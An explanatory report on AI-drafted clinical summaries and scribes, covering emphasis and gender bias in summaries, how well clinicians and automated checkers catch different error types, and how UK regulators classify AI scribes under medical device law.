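| Qwen3 4B, occupation | 79.8 | 82.9 | 89.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, occupation | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 90.3 |

Attention steering was far better than asterisks when the model had to override its training. Summarizing a record is closer to the occupation task, since the model has to pick out the right facts from a lot of text. On that task, the larger model did as well with asterisks as with attention steering, so a hospital should probably try asterisks first.

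In another test, the answer to a question was in one of 30 passages. Models often overlook passages in the middle of a long text, and SEKA corrected this when it highlighted only those passages. When it highlighted all 30, the problem got slightly worse. The team that highlighted nearly everything in its discharge notes still improved its results, but its notes were short and it used a prompt.

A fact's position in a health record may also affect how accurately models answer questions about it. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) divided patients' records into ten periods and tested six older models on questions about each. Accuracy was 59.5% in the best period and 37.6% in the worst. This gap exaggerates the effect of position, because the best and worst of ten results will differ even by chance. On average, the models were only 2 percentage points less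 accurate in the middle of the record than elsewhere.

No published study appears to have tested attention steering on medical summaries, or measured whether using it to make a repeat scan more prominent causes the summary to omit a dose. The nearest studies use attention differently. *AgenticSum* uses the model's attention to decide which sentences of a record to keep before summarizing it, and *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) uses it to trace summary sentences back to their source. *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to attend to clues that annotators have marked, but for diagnosis.

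### The argument that accuracy is not enough

Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan made a general case for testing emphasis in "AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy", a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA in 2024. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Several accurate summaries of one record can differ in what they select and how they frame it.
2. Framing affects clinical decisions.
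3. Checking that a summary is accurate is therefore not enough.

EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes a test in which researchers ran the same prompt on the same discharge documents several times in ChatGPT-4. The summaries listed different conditions and emphasized different parts of the patient's history. They also changed when the prompt mentioned a concern about a heart attack or pneumonia. Some of this tailoring is useful, since a doctor worried about the heart wants the heart history first, but it becomes dangerous if the summary leaves out the evidence for pneumonia.

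One of their examples doesn't fit the argument, because it is a hallucination that an ordinary accuracy check would catch. ChatGPT added "fever" to a report that mentioned only chills and a cough, which could tip a doctor towards diagnosing pneumonia.

Later evidence supports the first premise. Rickman's pairs are the best example, because he also checked for invented diagnoses. Outside medicine, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that about 22% of summaries of news interviews and product reviews had a different sentiment from the source. Most of these shifts were to or from neutral, and no model completely reversed the sentiment in more than 4% of its interview summaries or 4% of its review summaries.

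Decades of psychology research support the second premise. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites experiments in which people judged the same information differently depending on how it was presented, including in clinical decisions. For example, people rated a treatment as more effective when it was described in positive terms. But no trial seems to have shown that clinicians make different decisions when an AI summary emphasizes different facts. Alessa and colleagues assume such an effect. Rickman argues that it is likely when care managers decide who gets help, but notes that the managers also assess people in person.

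Some evidence also suggests that poor emphasis often does little harm. In a hospital study covered by TechTarget, doctors reviewing AI discharge summaries complained of "insufficient emphasis" on some details, but rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. The omissions reportedly did not change immediate treatment decisions. This is reassuring about the doctors who reviewed the drafts, but a family doctor who has only the summary is in a weaker position.

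The conclusion still follows if the second premise is weakened to say that emphasis sometimes affects decisions, because a hospital would still have a reason to check it. When the viewpoint appeared, its authors could find no comprehensive standards beyond summaries being "consistently accurate and concise", as a University of Maryland School of Medicine press release quotes them. At least one broader tool now exists. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a rating form that also covers organization, clarity and usefulness. Seven doctors used it to rate 779 summaries, and their ratings were fairly consistent. But reviewers apply the form to one summary at a time, so they could still approve both of Gemma's summaries.

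Clinicians also choose what to include, because no summary can cover everything. A tired doctor may make a repeat scan easy to miss, just as a model may. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated family practice records, found that ratings were more consistent for the AI summaries than for the clinicians'. The clinicians took over seven minutes on average to read the notes, which is unrealistic in a ten-minute appointment, so their everyday summaries may well be worse than those in the study.

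This is a good reason to compare AI summaries with doctors' summaries instead of an imaginary neutral one, but accuracy alone is still not a sufficient test for either. A model also applies the same habits to every record, whereas the habits of many doctors may partly cancel out unless they share a bias, as they sometimes do. But a model's bias is much easier to measure, because it can summarize the same patient's record once as a man's and once as a woman's without the first summary affecting the second.

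### A test of emphasis

A hospital could test emphasis with a list of must-keep facts, a check of order and length, and paired records. A clinician should write the list before seeing any summary, so that the summary doesn't influence what seems important. For the invented record, a list for the family doctor might be:

- new atrial fibrillation
- apixaban 5 mg twice daily, just started
- no history of bleeding
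- 7 mm lung nodule, likely benign
- repeat CT in 6 months.

The version for the family doctor in the first section contains all five. It also passes a simple length check, since 16 of its 30 words are about the scan. But the repeat CT begins at word 26, when 83% of the text has gone by. If the hospital's rule is that anything the reader has to do must come first, the summary fails. This version would pass:

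> Please arrange a repeat CT chest in 6 months for a 7 mm lung nodule, likely benign. The patient has new atrial fibrillation and no history of bleeding. We started apixaban 5 mg twice daily.

If the hospital gets this order by emphasizing the scan, it has to check every item on the list again, because the summary may now present the dose less well.

For the paired test, the hospital would add "Mr Smith, 72" to one copy of the record and "Mrs Smith, 72" to the other. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, also changes the gender and the name separately to find out which matters, and excludes conditions that only one sex can have. Other details are worth changing too. One audit cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* found that a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language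 and insurance did not. Adding "history of depression" to the record could reasonably add a line to the summary, but it shouldn't change the line about the nodule.

The must-keep list will catch the most obvious differences, such as a summary that mentions only "a recent scan", and comparing the pair can reveal smaller ones. Suppose the model writes "He requires a repeat CT in 6 months for a 7 mm lung nodule, likely benign" and "She has a 7 mm lung nodule, likely benign, with a repeat CT in 6 months". Both keep the facts, but only the first says that the patient needs the scan. Gemma used "require" 1,845 times for men and 1,498 times for women.

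The hospital would need many such pairs. Suppose it generates 20 summaries of each version, and the repeat CT comes first in 14 of the man's and 8 of the woman's. If gender made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 11% of the time. Running more summaries of this one record would show whether gender makes a difference for Mr and Mrs Smith, but the hospital would learn more by spreading the same effort over a hundred different patients.

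## Whether clinicians catch the errors before signing

Hospitals normally have a clinician review every AI draft before it goes out, and regulators also rely on this review. How well the review works depends on the type of error.

### What a reviewer can see

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Two of the products wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, and the note included an examination section describing the rash. A reviewer who remembers that this was a phone call can see the mistake without a transcript.

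Other errors are harder to see. Most of the examples below come from the invented record in the first section.

| Error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Added claim | "You have an appointment at the lung clinic next month" | Often the draft alone, if the reviewer knows the patient |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | "PE" (pleural effusion) becomes "pulmonary embolism" | The record, and knowing what its writer meant |
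| Omission | No mention of the repeat CT | The record |
| Lost uncertainty | "The nodule is benign" | The scan report |
| Changed order | The repeat CT comes last | The record, to see what is urgent |

A doctor who knows the patient well may remember the repeat scan without looking it up, but the doctor who signs a discharge summary may have first met the patient that morning.

Doctors may also not regard lost uncertainty as an error. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), compared clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. A clinician who writes notes this way is unlikely to object when a model does the same.

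### A trial in a children's emergency department

Perhaps the most direct evidence on what doctors catch comes from *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. Staff assembled one group's discharge documents from the usual templates, while an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers drafted the other group's. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

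At follow-up, families' understanding matched the record about equally closely in the two groups (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). If the scale runs from 0 to 1, a gain of more than 10 percentage points is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The analysis left out 36 of the 153 children, which also makes the comparison less reliable.

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI-written drafts (83%) before signing, but they were much better at catching one type of error than another.

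| Error in the draft | Corrected | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 18 of 22 | 82% | 61% to 93% |
| Wrong abbreviation expansion | 6 of 22 | 27% | 13% to 48% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. They are wide, so the true detection rate for wrong expansions could be as low as one in eight or almost as high as one in two. The intervals don't overlap, though, and if all 44 errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. But the errors may not be independent. If the model misread the same abbreviation in several drafts, or one hurried doctor signed many of them, the uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

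Yesil's explanation is that doctors easily spot claims with no support in the chart but skim past a plausible expansion of an abbreviation. Checking the chart may not help much, because a doctor who looks up "pulmonary embolism" and finds "PE" in the notes could take that as confirmation. The problem also occurs elsewhere. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of 16 clinics in Kenya, found that the tool's hallucinations most often involved wrongly expanded acronyms or drug names.

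After review, 16 wrong expansions and four unsupported additions remained in the signed documents. None of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for doctors was rated seriously consequential. This is somewhat reassuring, but with only 58 AI-assisted records, finding none is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The ratings were also for records that doctors read, and a parent is less likely than a doctor to notice that a diagnosis makes no sense.

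These detection rates matter when a hospital chooses between prompts. Suppose two prompts each cause ten errors per hundred letters, but one produces only unsupported additions and the other only wrong expansions. At the trial's rates, clinicians would miss about two of the additions and about seven of the wrong expansions. A hospital that compared only the drafts would not see this difference in the signed letters.

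Yesil gives no detection rates for omissions, lost uncertainty or changes in order, so these figures can't show whether doctors catch those errors less often than unsupported additions.

### Time and quality in Kyoto

Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, assessed finished documents instead of individual errors. In early 2025 they randomly assigned 21 doctors in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital to edit AI drafts or to write from scratch with matching templates. Each doctor was asked to produce a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six invented patients, and 17 finished. The drafts came from a small Gemini model that extracted facts from the record and put them into a template. Eye specialists then scored the documents out of 10 without being told who or what had written them.

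| Document | Unedited draft | Written from scratch | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The doctors' edits improved the drafts, adding 1.8 points to the summaries' scores and 2.7 to the letters'. The edited drafts also scored higher than the documents written from scratch, although for summaries the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

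Editing a draft took about 59 seconds less than writing from scratch for summaries, but about 53 seconds more for referral letters. A doctor who needed both would have saved about six seconds per patient. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the interval for summaries ranges from two and a half minutes saved to half a minute lost. Takayama and colleagues suggest that rigid templates suit referral letters badly because doctors like to write them in their own way. Doctors who had just written the summary from scratch may also have known the case better than those who had only checked a draft, and so written the letter faster.

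The quality scores are less reliable than the trial design suggests. Only one specialist scored each case, and two of the five specialists had also written the invented records. The department had helped develop the software. The scorers correctly identified 60% of the edited drafts and 76% of the summaries written from scratch, so they weren't fully blinded. The model was also set to always pick the most probable token, so the 48 unedited summaries were probably near-copies of six texts.

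The bigger limitation here is that nobody counted the errors in the drafts and checked which ones remained after editing. The scoring covered hallucinations and comprehensiveness, but a higher score could come from a corrected dose, a restored fact or a better sentence. The doctors also had no real patients waiting while they edited.

### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers who plant errors know exactly what a reviewer should have caught. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes one such experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard reporting scale. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

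| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contradictory information. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

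The experiment probably overstates the problem for medical summaries. Rating a mammogram is a matter of judgement, whereas a doctor can look up whether a sentence in a letter is right, though the doctor has to doubt it first. The review found no studies that directly tested whether fluent, assured text makes automation bias worse. If it does, steering towards a confident tone would make errors harder to catch, in addition to removing words like "likely".

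### How far to rely on review

The best argument for review is how many errors would get through without it. In the paediatric trial, all 22 unsupported additions would have reached the final documents instead of four. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes a study in which 7% of AI-drafted replies to patients would have been unsafe if doctors had left them unedited. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors from language models may be harder to spot, though, because they usually appear in sentences that make sense, whereas a misheard word often produces nonsense.

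Doctors can also correct a draft from things they know but nobody has written down, which no software can do.

The main argument against relying on review is that clinicians miss too many errors. In the Kenyan clinics, the tool gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of them (58%) appeared in the final documentation. Clinicians left the documentation unchanged in 62% of visits. Their task differed from checking a summary, because the tool commented on their notes and suggested treatment. It also helped remove risks from 118 of the clinicians' own notes. Even so, review that lets through more than half of the harmful advice is a weak safeguard.

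Editing can also remove useful details. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports on a Korean study in which six emergency doctors wrote 300 discharge notes from scratch and edited 300 AI drafts. The edited notes scored higher than the manual ones for completeness (4.23 against 4.03 out of 5) and correctness (4.38 against 4.20), but the unedited drafts scored highest for completeness, at 4.34. These average scores don't show whether the doctors cut only unnecessary details or also some that the next doctor needed.

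Checking and correcting drafts also takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each scribe note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) covers a large study of AI-drafted replies, in which errors and unnecessary details could leave doctors with more editing. Hospitals buy these tools partly to save time, so clinicians are under pressure to skip the slow step of going back to the record. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, reports that the documents differ on what a clinician's check is supposed to detect.

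Clinician review is therefore worth keeping, but it can't make up for a prompt that tends to make summaries omit follow-up plans or expressions of doubt. A hospital has no good estimate of how many of these omissions its doctors would catch.

### Comparing drafts with signed versions

A hospital can produce such an estimate itself by keeping the unedited drafts. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) traced AI-written text from drafts into final discharge letters at a Dutch academic hospital. Tracing the text shows how much of it doctors keep, but a high share could mean either that the drafts were good or that nobody read them closely.

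Measuring what doctors miss requires checking the unedited draft against the record for errors, then seeing which ones remain after signing. The paediatric trial's detection rates come from this kind of comparison. Yesil recommends that hospitals audit their software this way instead of counting edits.

Estimating how often clinicians catch a given type of error, to within about 10 percentage points, takes up to 96 errors of that type. At the paediatric trial's rate of 22 wrong expansions in 58 drafts, finding that many would mean checking about 250 drafts. Rarer errors would require more, so a hospital might do better to deliberately leave facts and hedges out of drafts about invented patients and ask its doctors to review them.

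### Links from each sentence to its source

Some methods, such as the one in *From Attribution to Abstention*, can link each sentence of a summary to the passage that supports it. A doctor who clicks on "The nodule is benign" would see "likely benign" in the scan report and could restore the missing word in seconds. No published trial appears to have measured whether such links help doctors catch more errors.

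Links from the summary to the record are likely to help with some errors more than others. If the summary wrongly expands "PE" to "pulmonary embolism", the link leads to "PE", which looks right. An omitted fact has no sentence in the summary to link from. The software could also mark every passage of the record that the summary doesn't use, but in a long record most of those passages would be rightly left out, so the doctor would still have a lot to read.

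### Automated fact checks

A second model can check the draft against the record without getting tired, and this works fairly well for statements that are in the summary. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues cite a test on hospital summaries in which the best version of an AI checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements.

Omissions are much harder to detect. For their companion paper, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. They tested eight ways of asking a model to judge a note against its transcript, and measured how often it scored the flawed note below the clean one. Guessing would give 0.50. The eight methods reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

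Their explanation is that "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check. It did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The must-keep list in the previous section works the same way, except that a clinician chooses the facts. The table shows how often each check flagged a note on its own, without a clean copy for comparison.

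| Check | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight versions | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact list, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact list, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The one-prompt check finds more omissions, while the version with separate steps raises fewer false alarms and identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can add it at once. Both miss most omissions. In *One note in three*, 15.4% of notes had an omission. If a hospital ran the one-prompt check on 1,000 such notes, the check would flag about 57 of the 154 notes with an omission and about 52 of the others. Nearly half the alerts would be false, and about 97 notes with omissions would pass. These figures are rough estimates, because the settings that worked on the test notes did not carry over to notes from real products.

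Both checks also failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. For example, the plan might omit the repeat CT while a line near the end still mentions "the scan in six months". Because the fact is still in the note, the checks don't detect the loss of emphasis.

The result of an automated check depends heavily on its instructions. Fox and colleagues had a model review suspected errors in the scribe notes. It confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject anything doubtful, and 79.0% when given a lenient instruction. Two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 errors that the strict review had confirmed. But they also judged that a sample of important suspected errors it had rejected were real, so the strict review misses genuine errors too. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs its own automated checks, although these results do little to promote them.

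In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested a checker on AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford. They gave it up to five similar past messages with the doctors' replies as examples of local practice. On 100 messages, it found 58% of the specific errors a physician marked, and 44% of its flags were correct. Without the past messages, those figures were 29% and 23%.

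The checker and the physician also flagged different kinds of problems. The physician found clinical reasoning problems in 54 messages and communication or readability problems in 16, while the checker found them in 36 and 32. A doctor who gets many alerts about style may stop reading them before reaching the one about a missing scan. However, only one physician set the standard, and another might have marked different errors.

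A check against the record also can't catch a mistake that is already in the record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) inserted AI-generated content into older hospital records and had models summarize them. The summaries included diagnoses, worded as possibilities, that the original records did not support, and standard metrics missed them. The inserted content was artificial, and the researchers did not test how such errors build up over several rounds. But if a doctor signs a note that wrongly mentions "possible pneumonia", the next summary can repeat it, and the signed note will count as support for it in both the source link and the fact check.

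## The United Kingdom's rules on AI-written summaries

In Great Britain, an AI scribe that drafts a letter for a clinician to check usually falls outside medical device law, but one that suggests its own diagnoses is covered. Regulators took this position in July 2026. Before then, the National Health Service (NHS) treated scribes that summarize as likely medical devices.

### How the position changed

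In 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, issued guidance that distinguished transcribing a consultation from summarizing it. Under the guidance, an AI scribe that summarized was likely to be a medical device. According to the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, a company that wanted to join the NHS registry of scribe suppliers had to register its product as a Class I device with the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

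Manufacturers of products in Class I, the lowest-risk class, declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. Only products in Class IIa and above need certification from an outside body, so the scribe's registration did not show that anyone independent had tested it. Registration did give the manufacturer a legal duty to monitor the product after sale. Manufacturers of software outside device law have no such duty, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which records a discussion among regulators, companies and clinicians in February 2026 and is not official policy.

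In September 2025, the UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* announced an expert commission and stated that regulatory uncertainty was holding back AI scribes. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* lists "Ambient Voice Technology", the official name for AI scribes, among the urgent questions the commission would advise on.

*Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which the MHRA published on 29 July 2026, states that products are not medical devices if their manufacturers intend them only to transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. This applies in England, Scotland and Wales, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. The law itself did not change. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the trade association techUK calls the earlier treatment of scribes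 as devices "a cautionary, interim position".

### Intended purpose

Under the new position, software is a medical device if its intended purpose includes, for example, diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer states in the product's labels, instructions and promotional materials.

Software can be useful in a hospital without being a medical device. The MHRA gives the example of a tool that summarizes a meeting between clinical experts. The summary may help a doctor choose a treatment, but the tool's purpose is to document the meeting. By the same reasoning, software that drafts discharge summaries isn't a device just because a summary can influence a family doctor's decisions.

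Manufacturers can't avoid the law with a disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if their websites or sales presentations make medical claims. The MHRA also tells them to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation.

Whether a product counts as a medical device does not depend on its technology, so simple language would presumably be treated the same whether it came from a prompt or a steering vector. Unintended outputs don't automatically change a product's status either. A scribe that invents a diagnosis is still an administrative tool if its manufacturer designed and sold it as one. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of hallucination by design before they rely on warnings. But products that are not devices fall outside its remit, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), so it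 has little power to enforce this for most scribes.

### The MHRA's nine examples

The guidance contains nine examples. The last column of this table shows whether each product prioritizes, highlights or interprets findings, or writes for the patient.

| No. | What the product does | Device? | Prioritizes, highlights, interprets or addresses the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes a consultation | No | No |
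| 2 | Summarizes a consultation | No | Not mentioned |
| 3 | Sorts information into forms such as problem and medicine lists | No | May point out missing data |
| 4 | Suggests codes for clinical terms that someone said aloud | No | No |
| 5 | Drafts a discharge summary or letter, partly from the patient's record | No | Not mentioned, though letters can go to patients |
| 6 | Summarizes, with optional "generated insights" on diagnosis, follow-up or treatment | Yes | Interprets |
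| 7 | Does the same as example 2, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment | Yes | Only in the marketing |
| 8 | Saves transcripts without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them | Yes | Interprets and acts |
| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes | Interprets |

In the first five examples, a clinician reviews the output and the product adds no clinical advice of its own. For examples 3 and 5, the MHRA specifies that the manufacturer does not intend the product to "derive or recommend any new information" that would affect the clinician's decisions. The products in examples 6, 8 and 9 do interpret a patient's information, and they are devices.

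None of the nine products ranks findings by urgency or has a setting for tone, and the MHRA does not describe any of them as writing for a patient. Example 3 comes closest to changing emphasis, since its reminder that the allergies are missing directs the clinician's attention, but its lists don't rank findings.

Example 5 may also change the status of a type of product that the MHRA had studied as a device. The MHRA used Safe Summarisation, NHS England's tool for drafting discharge summaries, as a case study in monitoring AI medical devices and managing their updates. The case study was part of the AI Airlock, a programme for testing how regulation works in practice. A similar scribe would now seem to fall outside device law unless its manufacturer stated a medical purpose.

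### Three settings of one product

The MHRA has not said how it would treat style settings, so the analysis here is based on its examples. Suppose a scribe drafts letters for a clinician to check, as in example 5, and its manufacturer adds settings for simpler language, a reassuring tone and putting urgent findings first.

Simplifying the language is the least likely to change the product's status. "You now take a blood thinner called apixaban" restates information already in the record. The status is less clear when the model adds explanations, which a good patient letter often needs. Explaining what atrial fibrillation is provides general information, but explaining what a blood result means for a particular patient is closer to interpretation.

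The MHRA workshop discussed a similar case, in which the company Numan planned to have its AI health coach explain customers' blood test results. Participants thought the coach might approach the legal boundary once it used or interpreted a person's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They were also unsure whether telling someone they are anaemic, rather than low in iron, would count as a direct diagnosis.

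Removing the clinician's review could matter more than changing the wording. If the software sent the simplified letter straight to the patient's phone, none of the first five examples would fit. The product in Example 8 also skips review, but it orders tests too, so the example doesn't show whether skipping review alone would make a scribe a device. If the scribe were a device for other reasons, its class could depend on who uses it. For products that lay people use, even an indicative diagnosis may count as a direct one, which would generally put the product in Class IIa.

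A reassuring tone would probably not change whether the product counts as a medical device either. "We will check the spot again in six months to make sure" adds no clinical information to the record, but "The spot is harmless" does, because the record says only "likely benign". Workshop participants thought a product was more likely to count as a device if it stated new information as definite, as in "You have this disease", than if it said "You may have this disease".

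But the manufacturer presumably doesn't intend the tone setting to delete "likely", and an unintended output doesn't by itself create a medical purpose. The setting could therefore turn doubtful findings into definite ones without making the scribe a medical device. The scribe might count as one if the manufacturer advertised that the setting "reduces anxiety in cancer patients". That resembles the claim in example 7 that a scribe "improves patient outcomes", and the participants thought that verbs such as "reduce" tended to imply a medical purpose.

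"Put urgent findings first" is the hardest case, and the answer may depend on how the software chooses the order. The clinician who wrote the invented record asked for a repeat CT in six months. Software that moves every such request to the top only rearranges the record, much like the product in example 3. But nobody wrote down whether the nodule or the new heart rhythm problem is more urgent. If the model decides, it adds a new clinical judgement to the letter, and the manufacturer presumably wants readers to act on it. That seems to break the condition about new information in examples 3 and 5.

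Of the three settings, this one therefore has the strongest case for treating the software as a medical device, especially if the seller advertises that it "assesses" urgency, another verb on the workshop's list. If the software also estimated the chance that the nodule is cancer, and doctors were meant to rely on that estimate when choosing treatment, it would probably be Class IIa under the MHRA's reasoning.

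One objection is that every summary puts something first and leaves something out, yet the MHRA accepts that a scribe can summarize without being a device. If choosing an order were enough to create a medical purpose, the scribe in example 2 would be a device too. The distinction would then have to depend on what the manufacturer says the product is for. Oddly, a scribe that ranks findings without anyone having planned it would stay outside device law, while one that ranks them openly might fall under it, even though it is easier to test.

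A hospital could also add "put urgent findings first" to the prompt. The manufacturer's stated purpose would not change, so the product would probably keep its status. The MHRA does not explain whether the hospital would take on any of the manufacturer's duties.

### Arguments for and against the change

NHS England and the MHRA explained the change in a joint letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). They described the approach as clear and proportionate to risk, and announced national support for hospitals that adopt scribes, starting with outpatient clinics. The letter includes no figures on how often scribes make errors.

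Their position relies heavily on clinicians checking the drafts, but the MHRA had warned a month earlier that users may check an AI system less carefully as they come to trust it, so human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control. This fits the evidence from the children's emergency department, where doctors caught most unsupported additions but missed most wrongly expanded abbreviations.

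techUK, which represents technology companies, supports the change. It argues that most scribes are administrative tools, and that a framework with identical requirements for a scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm would be neither proportionate nor coherent. The first point has some force, since a scribe does save typing. The second is weaker because device law already has different classes. A scribe in Class I needs no outside certification, whereas an imaging algorithm in Class IIa does.

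techUK also points out that hospitals can still require device status when they buy a scribe. This may be less simple than it sounds. A product that only summarizes is no longer a device, so a supplier would seemingly have to claim a medical purpose to qualify, as in example 7. It would then need evidence for that claim.

The Royal College of Physicians objects that scribes decide what is important enough to include in a summary, and that these decisions can influence care. Rickman's paired summaries of men and women support the first point. However, the legal test is what a manufacturer intends a product to do, and a product can affect care without having a medical purpose. The college's argument is therefore a stronger reason to change the law than to think the MHRA has misread it.

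The college also warns that two similar products could have different legal status because of their marketing. This is the case with the MHRA's examples 2 and 7, which have the same function but different legal status. The college expects individual doctors and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for errors, and it fears that safety incidents could later reduce confidence and lead to tighter restrictions.

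The college's argument about integration is less convincing. Its digital health lead, Anne Kinderlerer, says the decision could leave the NHS with tools that don't work together. But in its letter, NHS England tells hospitals to buy scribes that can connect to their electronic record systems, whatever the scribes' legal status.

Doctors and patient advocates also object that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. Experts raised concerns about "lossy compression", in which the software discards sounds it treats as unnecessary before it transcribes the recording. If it discards a quiet "no", an instruction to preserve every negation can't restore it, because the language model never receives the word.

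### Healthwatch England's cases

In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, warned about errors in AI scribes' notes and letters. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four cases that the watchdog collected. These cases match several of the error types in the first section.

| What happened | Type of error |
|---|---|
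| A test result of "null demyelination" became "demyelination" | Lost negation |
| A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name | Inaccuracy |
| A summary left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine | Omission |
| A note recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed | Hallucination |

Demyelination is damage to the protective covering of nerves and occurs in multiple sclerosis. The patient therefore received a letter or note that reported signs of a serious disease when the test had found none.

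These are scribe errors, and nothing in the account suggests that steering caused them. The scribe's speech recognition may have got the drug name wrong. An instruction to write more simply could plausibly make a model drop a word like "null", but nobody has shown that this happened here. The cases also can't be used to work out an error rate, because Stanciuc reports that 27 different scribes are in use in the NHS in England but not how many notes they have written.

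Patients were often the ones who noticed the errors. This is worrying because a patient can easily spot a drug they have never taken, but may have no way to know that a diagnosis is missing the word "null".

Tortus, the company behind the prompt experiments described earlier, had declared its scribe a Class I device by the time of the MHRA workshop, so Stanciuc is not quite right that no scribe in use has device status. Stanciuc is also not quite right to present device status as requiring safety tests before hospitals used the scribes, because Class I status would not have required independent testing. That status could still have helped after the errors occurred, because the manufacturer would have had a legal duty to monitor its product.

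The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, may provide better evidence. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, says in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that it has begun investigating AI scribes in hospitals, where their use is growing faster than understanding of their risks.

### Duties that still apply

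Two NHS clinical risk standards apply in England whether or not a scribe is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the suppliers of health software, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other organizations that use it. Under each standard, the organization it covers must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case, which sets out the evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable.

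For a scribe with a reassuring tone, the hazard log might include "letter presents a doubtful finding as definite". The hospital would then rate how likely and how serious this is, and decide how to reduce the risk, for example by adding a rule to the prompt about preserving doubt and testing it on old records. The standards describe this process but don't set a maximum error rate or require any particular test of readability, tone or emphasis, so a hospital could follow them and still overlook the hazard.

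NHS England also still has guidance on adopting scribes, and the joint letter adds a list of arrangements that hospital boards should have in place. Several of these are relevant to steering:

- Clinicians review and approve anything a scribe writes before anyone relies on it for patient care.
- The hospital considers automation bias and has clear arrangements for reporting incidents.
- It reviews any change in functionality that could alter the product's legal status.
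- Its contract lets it monitor performance and manage new risks, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

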